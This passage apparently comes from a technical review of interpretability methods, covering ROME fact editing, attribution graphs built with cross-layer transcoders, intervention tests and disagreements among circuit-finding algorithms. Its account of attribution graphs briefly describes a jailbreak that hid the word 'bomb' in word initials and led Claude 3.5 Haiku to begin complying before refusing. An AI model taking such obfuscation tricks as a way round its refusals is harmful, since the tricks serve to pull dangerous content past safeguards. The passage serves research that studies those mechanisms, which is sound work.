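Causal tracing uses denoising, the form of patching that restores original activations in a corrupted run, to find where a model recalls a fact. Meng and colleagues used this method in 2022 and then changed facts with ROME, their technique for editing the weights of an MLP layer. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that tracing results do not predict where editing works, even though edits had seemed likely to work best in the layers where tracing located the fact. As Makelov and colleagues summarise it, ROME can succeed even in layers that supposedly do not store the fact.

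The form of the edit helps explain this. Let W be the matrix that turns an MLP's hidden activation into its output, k the hidden activation for "Eiffel Tower", and v an output that would make the model answer "Rome". ROME changes W to

W′ = W + abᵀ

and chooses the vectors a and b so that W′k = v. One solution is

a = v − Wk, b = k/(k·k)

because then W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. (ROME's own solution also minimises the disturbance to other inputs.) Such a solution exists in any layer where k is not zero, whether or not Wk originally had anything to do with Paris. The edit can add an association that the layer never had.

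Suppose that layer 5 adds 4 to the logit of "Paris" and layer 9 adds nothing to the logit of "Paris" or "Rome". Tracing will identify layer 5 as the source of the model's answer. If a researcher edits layer 9 so that it adds 6 to the logit of "Rome", the model will answer "Rome", even though layer 5 still supports "Paris". Editing can therefore succeed at a layer that tracing doesn't identify, because a layer can be made to override an answer that it doesn't supply in the unedited model.

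Makelov and colleagues connect this to the subspace illusion. Across a wide range of middle layers in GPT-2 XL, they found subspace interventions that had nearly the same effect on an MLP's output as ROME edits. When they removed the part of each direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the interventions achieved less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. An edit may thus use a difference between subjects that normally does not affect the layer's output to trigger an output that the layer would not otherwise produce.

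This comparison avoids Wu and colleagues' objection to the patches trained on single pairs of facts, because it starts from the ROME edits themselves. It does not show that every successful edit works this way, since an edit in a layer that does store the fact might replace the old association directly.

Makelov and colleagues also cite studies in which editing one fact often failed to change other facts that follow from it. For example, a model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might still give directions to it through Paris. We would expect this if the edit only overrides one answer, although a model could also store a fact properly and fail to draw its consequences. Researchers choosing a layer to edit therefore have to compare edits in different layers, and check related questions as well as the edited one.

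## Attribution graphs tested by intervention

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. It traces estimated influences from the prompt's tokens through dictionary features to the next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic build these graphs and evaluates them on a small 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Each arrow in a graph implies that changing the feature where it starts should have a particular effect, so researchers can test the graph by changing that feature in the original model.

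### Transcoders

SAE features are hard to use in an attribution graph. They describe what an activation contains, but the next MLP transforms that activation nonlinearly, so one feature's influence on a later one depends on everything else in the input. A transcoder instead learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features. Within the residual stream, one feature then influences a later one through a fixed weight, the dot product of the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads.

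*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two on a model whose MLPs add up a few known vectors. The transcoder's vectors matched the known ones more closely, with an average cosine similarity about 53% higher than the SAE's.

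Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream x at one layer, but it can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. At layer ℓ, the activation strengths a and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ are

aℓ = JumpReLU(Eℓxℓ)

ŷℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ,ℓ aℓ

JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. The matrix E contains the directions the features read, and each D contains the directions one layer's features write to another layer. Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

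### Building a graph

Ameisen and colleagues construct a graph in five steps:

1. They replace every MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction. This "replacement model" for the 18-layer model has the same top prediction as the original on only 50% of test prompts. (The test leaves out tokens that the original predicts wrongly or with more than 80% confidence.)
2. They run the original model on the prompt, record where each attention head attends and how much each normalisation step rescales the activations, and hold these values fixed.
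3. They add the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction as a constant. In the graph, these constants are error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs.
4. They compute the edges. With attention and normalisation fixed, a source feature with strength a influences a target by a × w, where w sums the fixed linear connections between them. A target's incoming edges add up to its value before the threshold.
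5. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

Suppose that a "Texas" feature has a threshold of 2 and receives 3 from "Dallas", 0.5 from another feature and 1 from an error node. Its value is 4.5, so it is active. Without "Dallas" the value would be 1.5, so the graph implies that removing "Dallas" switches "Texas" off.

For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the inputs of every node so that they add up to 1. They then add up the influence along all paths. If the output gets 25% of its input from A and 75% from B, and B gets 40% of its input from A, the total influence of A is

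0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55

The default settings keep about 80% of the influence on the output while reducing the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

### Where a graph can depart from the model

After the third step, the replacement model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on the chosen prompt. The error nodes guarantee this even when the transcoder is poor, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. In one example from the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens and the rest from error nodes. In a graph for an obfuscated request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the request itself were error nodes, so nobody could trace why Haiku refused.

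Freezing attention leaves another gap, because the graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why a head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributes the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. They suggest attributing attention to pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to. With about 100 active features at each token, there are about 10,000 feature pairs for every two tokens, and several heads may act together.

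Graphs also show only active features by default. If the model answers a question because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features, those features are missing from the graph unless a researcher thinks to add them.

Finally, the features may be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Researchers can work around this by grouping features by hand, but the simplified graph then depends partly on their choices.

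### What an intervention can confirm

Researchers test a graph by inhibiting or amplifying a feature in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues usually set a feature to the negative of its normal strength, because setting it to zero often changes too little. They apply the change to the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, hold those outputs fixed, and let the later layers respond.

Some of the predictions cannot fail under this procedure. If the graph contains a direct edge from A to B and B reads from a layer within the chosen range, B must change by the predicted amount, because the edge and the intervention use the same linear weights. Effects further downstream do test the graph. For example, if A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token, inhibiting A should also weaken C and lower the token's score. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's output as the most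 important evidence, because the procedure does not guarantee them.

Ameisen and colleagues also freeze attention during their interventions, so a graph cannot fail their tests because of changes in attention. In one experiment on Haiku, the prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. Haiku began to comply, then started a new sentence with "However" and refused. The graph contained "new sentence" features that promoted "However". When Lindsey and colleagues set these features to zero with attention frozen, Haiku mostly refused directly, without "However", but when they let attention respond, Haiku went on complying. The frozen version therefore did not show the features' main role, which depended on attention.

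Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect, which also makes agreement easier to find. Lindsey and colleagues, however, fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

### How well predicted and measured effects agree

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much downstream features changed. The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of features identically. Influence through all paths also predicted effects on the output better than direct edges or activation strength. But the correlation uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the graphs correctly distinguish excitation from inhibition. The correlation may also include direct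 effects that the procedure guarantees.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) checks the signs of edges in a related type of graph, built from SAEs for conversations. For the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, the predicted and measured signs agreed in at least 95% of cases. The sizes agreed less well in longer conversations, where effects omitted from the linear estimate accumulate. The test provides little evidence about weak edges, whose signs are presumably harder to predict.

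A broader test by Ameisen and colleagues does not depend on individual edges. They made the same change in the original model and in the replacement model with its error nodes, then compared the resulting changes in the activations. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 differ by at least

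1 − 0.8² = 0.36

even if their lengths are ideal, so most of the error at this point seems to come from the direction of the change and not its size. Over further layers, the direction gradually became less accurate, and the size could be wrong by a large factor. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is to blame for the size, since it cannot rein in a growing change.

These results support short paths more than long ones. They also explain how most of the published case studies could succeed even though the replacement model is inaccurate many layers downstream. The case studies usually change whole groups of features and check only whether an effect goes in the expected direction.

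### A path that held: from Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the link between the two cities, or it could first identify the state. In the graph, one path leads from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to features that promote "Austin". A second path leads from "capital" through "say a capital" to the same features. The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas".

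Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the groups one at a time. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku output other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku output something other than a capital.

The researchers then built a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features where the original graph had "Texas" features. When they inhibited "Texas" in the original prompt and activated "California", Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a lower probability for "Austin", because many kinds of damage to the model could lower that probability, but damage alone would be unlikely to make it name the capital of the state the researchers had inserted.

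The swap alone would show only that the "California" features can control the answer. Together with the inhibition experiments, it is good evidence that Haiku normally uses the intermediate step, but these experiments don't show how much of the answer comes from that step and how much from the shortcut. Swaps with places other than US states sometimes needed a stronger edit, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into this mechanism.

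### A path that failed: unfamiliar names

When someone asks Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and says that it can't find such a person. In the graph, "can't answer" features promote the apology. They receive input from "unknown name" features and from features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. The latter input suggests that declining is the default. For Michael Jordan, "known answer" features inhibit both the "can't answer" and the "unknown name" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

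The results of several interventions were consistent with this account. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name seemingly random sports, including chess. Inhibiting them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it produce words that express uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to cause a refusal, though it might be expected to if those features promote "can't answer" features, which in turn promote a refusal. The edits that succeeded also needed strengths well above the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

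Other predictions were only partly confirmed. The 18-layer model's graph for the acronym "DAG" in "National Digital Analytics Group" contains a feature that promotes an A in the second position. Setting this feature to the negative of its normal strength had only a minor effect on the output, but an edit five times as strong had a larger one. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the group for A contained only this feature, while the group for D contained six, and that the A feature's influence was indirect.

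For "36+59=", the graph has one path for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size. Inhibiting the "ends in 6" features changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98 and left the approximate-size path mostly intact. Inhibiting the "ends in 9" features changed the answer to 91. Both results are consistent with two separate paths. The second contradicts the explanation that Haiku used the remaining digit twice, which would account for the 8 in 98 (9 + 9 = 18) but would give 92 instead of 91 (6 + 6 = 12).

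### The right output from the wrong computation

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output accurately while computing it differently. Ameisen and colleagues call the extent to which the mechanisms match "mechanistic faithfulness". Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a mismatch can arise with a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input:

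yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns these two features for each number. Olah then made 5% or so of the training examples identical, using the input p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises p as a whole and outputs it:

p × ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, p·p = 3, so the feature has strength 1 and outputs exactly p. This solution has a lower sparsity penalty because it handles p with one active feature instead of three.

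The difference appears when the first number falls from 1 to 0.5. The original layer then outputs (0.5, 1, 1, 0, …). The memorising feature now has strength 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so by itself it outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, …). A graph for p would therefore suggest that each output depends on all three inputs, although in the original layer each depends on only one.

Olah proposes adding a training penalty for differences between how the transcoder's output and the layer's output respond to small changes in the input. This removed the memorising feature in the toy model, though some other features remained slightly distorted. The penalty may be harder to apply to language models, because if they store many features in superposition, part of their response to small changes is interference that a transcoder shouldn't copy. Olah describes the whole note as very preliminary.

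Cross-layer transcoders can also diverge from the model's computation, because one feature can write to several layers. Suppose a model's first layer computes b = ReLU(a) and its second computes c = ReLU(b). A single feature with strength ReLU(a) can write both b and c. The reconstruction is perfect, but the graph has no step from b to c.

The sparsity penalty is lower for this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues give each feature a penalty of tanh(k × length × strength), where k is a constant and the length is that of all the feature's output vectors joined together. With k and the strengths set to 1 and output vectors of length 1, the penalty is tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89 for the single feature and 2 × tanh(1) ≈ 1.52 for separate features for b and c.

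Inhibiting the combined feature would not reveal the mistake, because c falls to zero in the original model whether or not the graph has the right path. To reveal it, a researcher would have to change only b and let the second layer respond. In the model, c would also change, while the graph implies it would stay the same.

Something similar may happen in practice. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, along with Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This simpler graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the features also reinforce each other in the model.

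Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make a replacement model respond to interventions more faithfully. As Ameisen and colleagues enlarged the dictionary for the 18-layer model, reconstruction improved, but the responses to interventions showed signs of becoming slightly less faithful. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that, on the study's own prompts, the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. The paper concludes that a poor decomposition cannot explain why one type of circuit is missing from that model's graphs. This conclusion is too strong. A close match makes large output errors unlikely, but the replacement could still predict the same tokens without the circuit, even if the original model uses it.

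### Tests by other researchers

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares a graph with a mechanism that other researchers had studied. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 has to continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later ones.

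Goodfire's researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 and examined the most influential features for this prompt. Many were clearly relevant, but they divided the task differently from the neurons. One of the strongest features promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, and the texts that activated it most included contrasts such as "pros and cons".

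The transcoder may have replaced a general comparison with a collection of special cases. But Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt, which favours features specific to that prompt, whereas the earlier study combined many prompts. The replication also measured each feature's direct contribution to the output without intervening on the feature. It therefore shows that the two descriptions differ, but not which is closer to what GPT-2 does.

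Studies also disagree about whether transcoders are better units than the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues set weakly active neurons to zero and found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) instead uses sparsified MLPs that keep the neurons as units. Transcoders reconstructed individual layers about as well as the sparsified MLPs did, but replacing the original MLPs with transcoders changed the model's predictions substantially more than replacing them with sparsified MLPs. The advantage in the earlier study may therefore be partly due to a weak baseline. The result also shows that errors of similar size in individual layers can affect the model's predictions differently.

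More groups can now run such tests. In *Circuit-Tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released an open library for finding feature circuits, also available through Neuronpedia. As a control, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares intervening on each group of labelled features with intervening on a random group of the same size and distribution over layers, drawn from features outside all the labelled groups. If both interventions have the same effect, the label does not explain that effect.

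### What a failed path refutes

Lindsey and colleagues defend attribution graphs as a way to generate hypotheses, which interventions then test. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and describe their published examples as selected successes. When the method works, a researcher may see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours. Guessing the mechanism in advance could take much longer.

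This is a good defence of the paths they tested. The evidence for the step from Dallas to Texas comes from Haiku's responses, and it would stand even if the rest of the graph were wrong. The defence doesn't cover the untested parts of a graph, or conclusions drawn from a missing path. Lindsey and colleagues accept the second limit. If their method found nothing dangerous in a model, they would treat that as only weak evidence of safety.

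If attribution graphs are hypotheses, a failed intervention should count as evidence against some part of the analysis. In the Michael Jordan example, the edge, the feature label or the replacement model could be wrong, and further measurements could help show which.

The edge from "unknown name" to "can't answer" is the easiest to check. If activating the "unknown name" features did not raise the "can't answer" features, the edge is missing or too weak in this prompt. If it did raise them, the problem lies later in the path, perhaps because the "basketball" features still outweighed them. Even a missing edge would not prove that the original graph was wrong, because that graph describes the Batkin prompt, and a different name can change the attention patterns and error nodes.

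A researcher can test the replacement model by making the same edit in it. If the replacement model refuses and Haiku does not, the replacement model is at fault. If neither refuses, the graph never implied a refusal, and the mistake was to read an arrow as a sufficient cause when it represents one contribution among many.

The prediction can fail because the features are mislabeled and track something other than unfamiliar names, as can happen with any dictionary feature. Researchers can rule out this explanation by stating the prediction in numbers. If a graph implies that inhibiting one feature will halve the strength of another, the result doesn't depend on how the two features are labeled.

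## Different circuit-finding algorithms, different circuits

An attribution graph describes a single prompt. To explain how a model performs a task on many prompts, researchers usually look for a circuit. Several algorithms now automate this search, but they often select different circuits for the same model and task.

### How the algorithms choose

Circuit-finding algorithms all start from a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from each component to every later one, because each component reads the sum of everything that earlier components have added to the residual stream. The graph for GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. Ablating the edge from u to v replaces u's contribution to v's input, usually with its value on a corrupted prompt, but doesn't change u's contribution to other components.

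ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, begins with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. It ablates one edge at a time and measures how far the output moves from the full model's, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. If C is the set of edges still present, ACDC removes edge e when

KL(full model ‖ C without e) − KL(full model ‖ C) < τ

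In ACDC, a higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit. Whether ACDC keeps an edge also depends on which edges it has already removed. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, ACDC removes the first one it tests and then has to keep the second.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to edges, so it doesn't need a separate run for each one. The score of an edge is

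(z′ − z)·∇L

where z and z′ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. The circuit consists of the edges with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.

The gradient at the clean prompt may differ from the gradient over the rest of the change. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore introduced EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In the earlier example, where x moves from 0 to 3 in ReLU(x − 1), the gradient at the starting point gave an estimate of 0. With five steps, EAP-IG uses the gradients at 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0, which are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.6, so the estimate is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, close to the true effect of 2.

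Mask methods such as Edge Pruning and DiscoGP choose all the edges together. Each edge has an adjustable number ℓ, which the sigmoid function σ converts into a value between 0 and 1 that acts as a probability of keeping the edge. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers, but not the model's weights, to minimise

error of the masked model + λ × average of σ(ℓ)

### Overlap and faithfulness

Researchers usually measure the overlap of two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one circuit. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 40, their overlap is 40/160 = 0.25, and each has 60 edges that the other lacks. The overlap is also 50/200 = 0.25 when a circuit of 50 edges lies entirely inside one of 200, but those circuits may differ only because of the choice of threshold.

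Overlap measures how many edges two circuits share, while faithfulness measures how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's. Two circuits can share most of their edges and still differ in faithfulness, because some edges matter much more than others. EAP's circuits were known to overlap strongly with circuits researchers had found by hand. But when Hanna and colleagues tested EAP on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, its circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. Many of the selected heads received no input from the rest of the circuit. The other methods succeeded with fewer edges because they gave a high score to the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP.

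They also tested circuits on each other's tasks. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category had an overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.58, counting components instead of edges. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The Jaccard index is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference.

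### Six algorithms on the indirect-object task

The most common test case is indirect-object identification (IOI), the earlier task in which GPT-2 has to supply the name "Mary" at the end of a sentence about John giving milk to her. The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely completions.

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used their library CircuitKIT to compare six algorithms on this task in GPT-2 Small. They checked each algorithm's 15 highest-ranked components against 15 attention heads from the published, manually found circuit. Besides the methods above, they tested EAP-GP, which averages gradients along a curved path; IBCircuit, which learns a mask; and CD-T, which splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts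 and follows both through the network.

| Algorithm | Published heads found | Overlap | Faithfulness (patching) | Faithfulness (zero ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 of 15 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 9 of 15 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP | 10 of 15 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| IBCircuit | 5 of 15 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 2 of 15 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| CD-T | 0 of 15 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

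Part of this disagreement comes from how the circuits were compared. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low scores to converting its variable number of edges into a fixed number of components, not to its search. Twelve of CD-T's top 15 components are MLPs, which the published list doesn't include, so at most three could have matched. The faithfulness scores are also for circuits larger than these 15 components. In other models, the same sparsity setting kept about 70% of all components, which makes high faithfulness easier to reach.

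*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking when ACDC and EAP-IG selected edges for a copying task in Pythia models. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits recovered 79 to 99% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 2 to 15% for EAP-IG circuits of the same size. The overlap between the two methods' circuits was 0.28 to 0.60 across all five models. Because the rankings conflict, neither comparison shows that one algorithm is better in general.

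### Several good circuits for one task

A single algorithm can find very different circuits that perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used DiscoGP to find a circuit for IOI in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. With all other edges set to zero, both circuits ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits with at least 91% accuracy had overlaps of 5 to 11%.

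The overlap on IOI is low, but it is higher than the 1.9% (about 46 shared edges) expected for two random circuits of these sizes. The search therefore selected some of the same edges again despite the penalty.

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If each edge adds approximately a fixed amount to the answer's score, different sets of edges can have the same total. For example, if four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4, a score of 5 can come from 1 + 4 or 2 + 3. A model with tens of thousands of edges has an enormous number of such combinations.

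The number of circuits that pass also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce. When Chen and colleagues trained Edge Pruning only to give the right answer on IOI, the lowest overlap between two runs was 0.06. When they trained it to match the full model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap was 0.34. So some of the variety comes from defining the behaviour loosely.

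Arbitrary choices can also change which circuit an algorithm finds. When ACDC tested the heads within each layer in different orders, the resulting circuits shared 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one of them. EAP selected different edges when the names in the prompts changed, although the names are irrelevant to the task.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much EAP-IG circuits depend on the sample of prompts. They resampled their datasets with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. Circuits from two such samples had an average overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks, compared with 0.79 for newly generated prompts.

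Circuits can differ partly because an edge's effect varies between prompts. For IOI in GPT-2, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean, and the standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean. An edge near the cut-off can therefore enter or leave the circuit depending on which prompts are sampled.

Changing the settings had an even larger effect in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits found by seven configurations of the EAP family with a median circuit computed from all seven. The lowest overlaps were 0.07 on IOI and 0.09 on a year-completion task.

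But these circuits were tiny. The overlap of 0.07 corresponds to circuits of nine and six edges that share one edge (1/14). The IOI circuits also disagreed with the full model on 69 to 82% of prompts. Low overlap between two circuits is not evidence that the model has two mechanisms for a behaviour if neither circuit reproduces that behaviour.

### Different edges, similar behaviour

Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits imply different computations. In their copying task, the prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They drew the words from four bands, grouped by frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control group. With three samples per condition and five models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they obtained 75 ACDC circuits.

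The average overlap between circuits from different frequency bands ranged from 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits from the same band overlapped by at most 0.03 more, so most of the variation came from rerunning ACDC on a new sample. Low-frequency circuits were larger in the four larger models, which could have suggested a special mechanism for rare words.

Functional tests did not support that interpretation. The edges found in all five conditions recovered from 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Adding the edges specific to one band raised accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97% as much as it did on that band. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

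This shared core works like a majority vote across runs, so it includes useful edges that some runs happened to drop.

Makou and colleagues also swapped residual-stream activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, at least 94% of these swaps made the model produce the other prompt's target, about the same percentage as for swaps within a band.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another, it had to use a memorised table. Ablations confirmed in six models that the rules depended on different components. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes the result for rare and common words more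 convincing, although the control used much simpler models.

### When a difference in circuits is a difference in explanation

Two circuits are different explanations if they predict different results for the same experiment. If a circuit for rare words represents a special mechanism, it should do worse on common words, and its activations should not be interchangeable with those for common words. The circuits in the copying task did not show these differences.

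The two IOI circuits already work on the same prompts, so testing each on the other's inputs can't distinguish them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms, each able to support the task on its own. If so, the second circuit should still work after the first is removed from the full model. Removing the first circuit's 1,158 edges left 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing. Removing the second circuit had the same effect.

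The circuits may depend on the edges they share, or the remaining edges may interfere with them. There is some evidence that they depend on shared edges. A set of 20 IOI circuits had only 11 edges in common, but those edges alone reached an accuracy of over 90%. Three of them, which form a chain from the input through the first MLP and a late attention head to the output, were enough for 86.7%.

Chen and colleagues object that none of the three edges is indispensable, since removing any one of them from the full model lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. They also found good circuits without the three edges when they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks, so the edges are replaceable for each order separately. But removing all three from the IOI circuits they had already found lowered the average accuracy to 52%. When they searched again for circuits that handle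 both orders without these edges, they found none with an accuracy above 80%.

The two studies, which share an author, are compatible. Chen and colleagues forced their search away from edges it had already used, while Makou and colleagues looked for what ordinary searches had in common. The circuits that ordinary searches find for a task can share a core even if many different circuits reproduce the right answers.

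It also matters whether a circuit is described by its components or by its edges. In the copying task, the accuracy of the strict core rose by 22 to 85 percentage points when Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of its components instead of only the selected edges. A list of important components can therefore look like a nearly complete explanation even if the selected connections between them are not enough to perform the task.

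### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers with several circuits to choose from might pick the one with the highest faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on four language-model tasks, running ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a mask method called Edge-SP 30 times each on every task. They compared circuits of equal size from the same algorithm. They measured faithfulness as the KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, where lower is better. Their behavioural score was usually the share of answers on 100 other prompts that matched the full model's. For both scores, they replaced signals outside the circuit with activations from other prompts.

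| Algorithm | Pairs in which faithfulness preferred the behaviourally worse circuit | Average behavioural loss in these pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |

The average losses are small, since one percentage point is one prompt in 100. Some disagreement is also unsurprising, because the KL divergence depends on the whole output distribution, while the behavioural score depends only on the answer.

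Some of the losses are larger. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by replacing parts of published ones, and 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs in that experiment differed by at least five points. Other kinds of ablation often gave higher rates of misranking.

Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to context distortion, in which replacing signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs of the components inside it. For example, a component in the circuit might compute ReLU(s + b), where s comes from inside the circuit and b from outside. With s = 2 and b = 1, it outputs 3. If the test replaces b with −3 from another prompt, it outputs 0. A circuit that relies on this component may score worse than one that reproduces the model's answers less well but tolerates the replacement.

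To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's original signals on some of the edges outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used to choose the edges and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of edges they considered was enough.

The experiment shows that changed inputs can cause misranking, but 96% is not an estimate of how often they do, because Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 restorations per pair. Restoring original signals also brings both circuits closer to the full model, which could change some correct rankings too.

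Context distortion is a particular concern for mask methods, because they optimise a circuit to work with the replaced signals. For example, the two IOI circuits with little overlap came from a search that set everything outside the circuit to zero. Their perfect accuracy shows that each can produce the right name when the rest of the model is zeroed, which never happens when the full model runs.

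## Circuit finding on models whose circuit is known in advance

When two algorithms find different circuits in GPT-2, researchers have no known correct circuit to check them against. They often use circuits found by hand as a reference, but these may be wrong too. Geng and colleagues tested the published circuit for a task in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. It scored only 34% on their behavioural test, and several algorithms found circuits that scored higher. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) reports that some components outside GPT-2's published circuit for indirect-object identification (IOI) affect the answer more than some inside it. For example, patching the first MLP, which is not in the published circuit, changed the answer almost every time.

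To test a circuit-finding algorithm, researchers can build a known circuit into a model, either by writing the model's weights directly or by training it to follow a chosen program. They can then count the algorithm's mistakes.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

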